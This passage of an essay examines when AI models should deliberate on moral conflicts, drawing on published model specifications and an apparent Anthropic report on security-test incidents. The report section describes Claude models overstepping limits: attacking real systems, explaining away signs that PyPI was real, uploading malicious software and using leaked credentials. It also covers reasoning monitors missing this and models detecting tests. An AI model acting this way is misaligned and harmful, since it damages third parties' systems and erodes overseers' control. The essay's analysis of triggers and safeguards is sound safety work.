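A learned predictor can still pick up signs that the other methods miss, such as a mention of a child or of money that belongs to someone else. But it is likely to fail on problems unlike those it learned from, and Greene thinks intuitions are least reliable on such problems.

The signals also require different amounts of compute, and a trigger is pointless if it requires more than the reasoning itself. Ten quick answers of 50 tokens each would take 500 tokens. Claude and GPT-5.5 reasoned so briefly in Madur's study that letting them reason every time would have used fewer tokens. For Qwen, which reasoned at length, the ten quick answers might save more tokens than they use.

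### When is reasoning worth it?

Even a perfect detector of conflict would not settle when to deliberate, because a model can be torn about something trivial or confident about something grave. A better rule weighs what deliberation is likely to do to the answer:

deliberate if pG > qL + c

Here p is the chance that reasoning replaces a worse answer with a better one, and G is how much better it is. The chance of the reverse is q, L is the resulting loss, and c is the burden of the reasoning itself, including any harm from delay.

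For a yes-or-no verdict, the sum of p and q cannot exceed the chance that the verdict changes. In Madur's study, verdicts changed about 20% of the time on disputed scenarios and 1% on the others. The table uses these rates, and all its other inputs are invented, including a penalty of 0.4 units per question for reasoning and equal values for G and L.

| 100 questions | Better answers | Worse answers | Value at stake in each | Gain − loss − cost |
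|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 14 | 6 | 10 | 140 − 60 − 40 = +40 |
| Disputed, weaker reasoning | 11 | 9 | 10 | 110 − 90 − 40 = −20 |
| Undisputed | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 − 0 − 40 = −30 |
| Undisputed, high stakes | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 − 0 − 40 = +60 |

Reasoning is more likely to change something when there is conflict, so the first row is more promising than the third. But in the second row the model reasons only slightly better than chance, and deliberating about disputed questions does more harm than good. In the last row there is no visible conflict, and the stakes alone justify deliberation. A trigger therefore needs to estimate the stakes as well as measure conflict.

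Estimating p and q is hard because someone has to judge which of two moral answers is better, and people will disagree about that in the very cases where the signal is strongest. Developers can at least count how many changes remove a contradiction, such as opposite verdicts on two wordings of the same case, and how many introduce one.

### After the trigger

A trigger only holds back the first answer. More reasoning is one possible next step, but it may not be the best one in the doctor's case.

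- Reasoning helps if the model already has the relevant facts. It might think of encouraging the patient to tell the daughter herself.
- Asking a person helps if a fact or a permission is missing. No amount of reasoning will reveal whether the patient knows that her daughter is at risk.
- Declining makes sense if the model can't get what it needs and a wrong answer would do serious damage.
- Keeping to a firm rule makes sense if a single bad exception would be disastrous, or if the reasoning itself is what might go wrong.

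The two best-known public documents on how AI models should behave both combine judgment with rules. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, explaining that it wants them to apply broad principles in novel situations instead of mechanically following specific rules. The constitution keeps "hard constraints" for some especially high-stakes behaviours. Anthropic thinks strict rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. In the constitution, it compares relying on Claude's judgment to trusting experienced senior professionals to use theirs without a rigid checklist.

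OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. It argues that more intelligent models will still need the rules, because intelligence doesn't settle how to trade one value against another. It adds that even where a model could work out the right behaviour with enough thought, a specific written rule saves that effort and leads to the same result in similar cases. Hare defended simple moral principles for people on similar grounds.

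In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks for good judgment where instructions don't address the situation, within the limits of human intent and oversight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same.

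The passages Mowshowitz quotes bear on what a model should do after a trigger. A user about to send an angry email might regret it later, and the model may point this out and help the user reflect. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made. Even if the model deliberates for a long time and correctly concludes that the email is a mistake, the user still decides whether to send it, because deliberation can improve the model's advice but doesn't give the model any more authority.

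Hard rules need a different approach. A request for help making a bomb, presented with a moving story about self-defence, may produce a strong conflict signal. But the rule has already settled that conflict, and reasoning about whether the story deserves an exception would defeat the rule's purpose. The model may still have to consider whether the rule applies, for instance if the user is writing a novel. A model biased toward finishing its task can then accept the rule but argue that it doesn't cover the situation.

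### A warning explained away

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, examines four incidents from that year in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In these tests, a model attacks a fictional target to retrieve a secret. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

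Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and wait for its target to download it. When it reached the site's bot protection, the model wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it noted that uploading to the real site would attack real people's software and was not acceptable. It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated and carried on. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real database.

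So the model detected the conflict, reasoned about it, and dismissed it by changing its view of the facts. The moral verdict was never in doubt, since the model had written that a real attack would be wrong. In De Neys's terms, uncertainty rose above the threshold and then fell below it again, and his stopping rule ends deliberation whether or not it fell for a good reason.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without the rest of the history. They judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps. The 79% would be more informative if we knew how often fresh copies mistake convincing fakes for real systems, because an isolated piece of output gives no hint that it might be staged. Still, the gap is very large, and the copies had the same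 weights as the original model. Copies that share a history will tend to agree with each other, so a useful trigger could compare the working model's judgment with that of a copy that hasn't been involved.

Anthropic reran the step at which the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the site was real. The model then mentioned that the site might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. It abandoned the plan in every rerun only when a line stated outright that the site was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

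When asked how likely it was that the target was real, the model answered 5%. When the questioner then asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% or less. The decision rule suggests that 5% should have been enough reason not to go ahead. If attacking real systems would do 1,000 units of harm and finishing the exercise is worth 10, a 5% chance that the target is real means an expected loss of 50. At 2%, the expected loss is still 20, twice the value of finishing.

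Two of the other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost always without question, that the exercise covered it. It therefore had no conflict to explain away, and when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, but still wrongly decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped at once, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

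Checking a model's deliberation by reading it can fail because the monitor may accept the same arguments the model did. Anthropic tested a new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident for this reason. Other safeguards, which block actions as they happen, would have caught it. A second evaluator is probably more useful if it sees the evidence and the proposed action but not the first model's argument for taking it.

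A firm rule could remove the need for the argument. Under the October Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task is described as a simulation or looks like one. Under that rule, it would not have mattered whether PyPI was genuine. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not just side effects. The objection has some force here, because uploading the package was a deliberate step in the plan and a model might argue that it was not a side effect. Claude's constitution has a softer version, under which a model that suspects a test would be prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

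Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI accepts that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns came in between. A trigger that fires once, early in a long task, may therefore lose most of its effect by the time it matters. It should probably check again before each action that would be hard to undo.

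### Testing a trigger

Developers could test a trigger on matched conflict and no-conflict cases, as psychologists do with people. In one version of the doctor's case, the disease is hereditary and the daughter could get treatment. In the other, it isn't hereditary and the daughter is merely curious, so both the patient's wishes and the likely consequences favour silence. The two versions should have the same length, tone and vocabulary, because otherwise the trigger might respond to complexity or to words like "disease" instead of the conflict.

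Suppose a developer tries two triggers on 100 pairs.

| | Fires on conflict cases | Fires on no-conflict cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger A | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Trigger B | 60 | 10 | 50 |

Trigger A catches more conflicts, but it fires on almost anything that sounds serious. Its 10-point difference is also within the margin of error, about 12 points for samples of this size. Trigger B misses 40 conflicts, but it clearly responds to something that differs within the pairs.

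The cases have to be hard enough. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers that every consideration supports, so they don't teach a model what to do when values conflict. Anthropic admits to a similar gap in its own testing. Before the incidents, its tests had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Famous dilemmas such as the trolley problem are also unsuitable, because a model may recognise them and repeat what it has read.

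Detecting conflict is only worthwhile if the deliberation that follows helps. To test this, the developer would randomly choose whether the model reasons on each case, regardless of whether the trigger fires, and have people compare the answers without knowing which came from reasoning. If reasoning improves 15 in 100 answers where the trigger fired and 14 in 100 where it didn't, the trigger detects conflict without identifying the cases that benefit from reasoning. The test should also include cases where the model should follow a firm rule or ask for a missing fact instead of reasoning more.

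Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. According to cheema, in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. A model that treats a situation as a test of its moral judgment may deliberate more carefully than it would for an ordinary user. The developer could check this by hiding some of the matched pairs inside long, routine tasks, so that the conflict appears many steps in.
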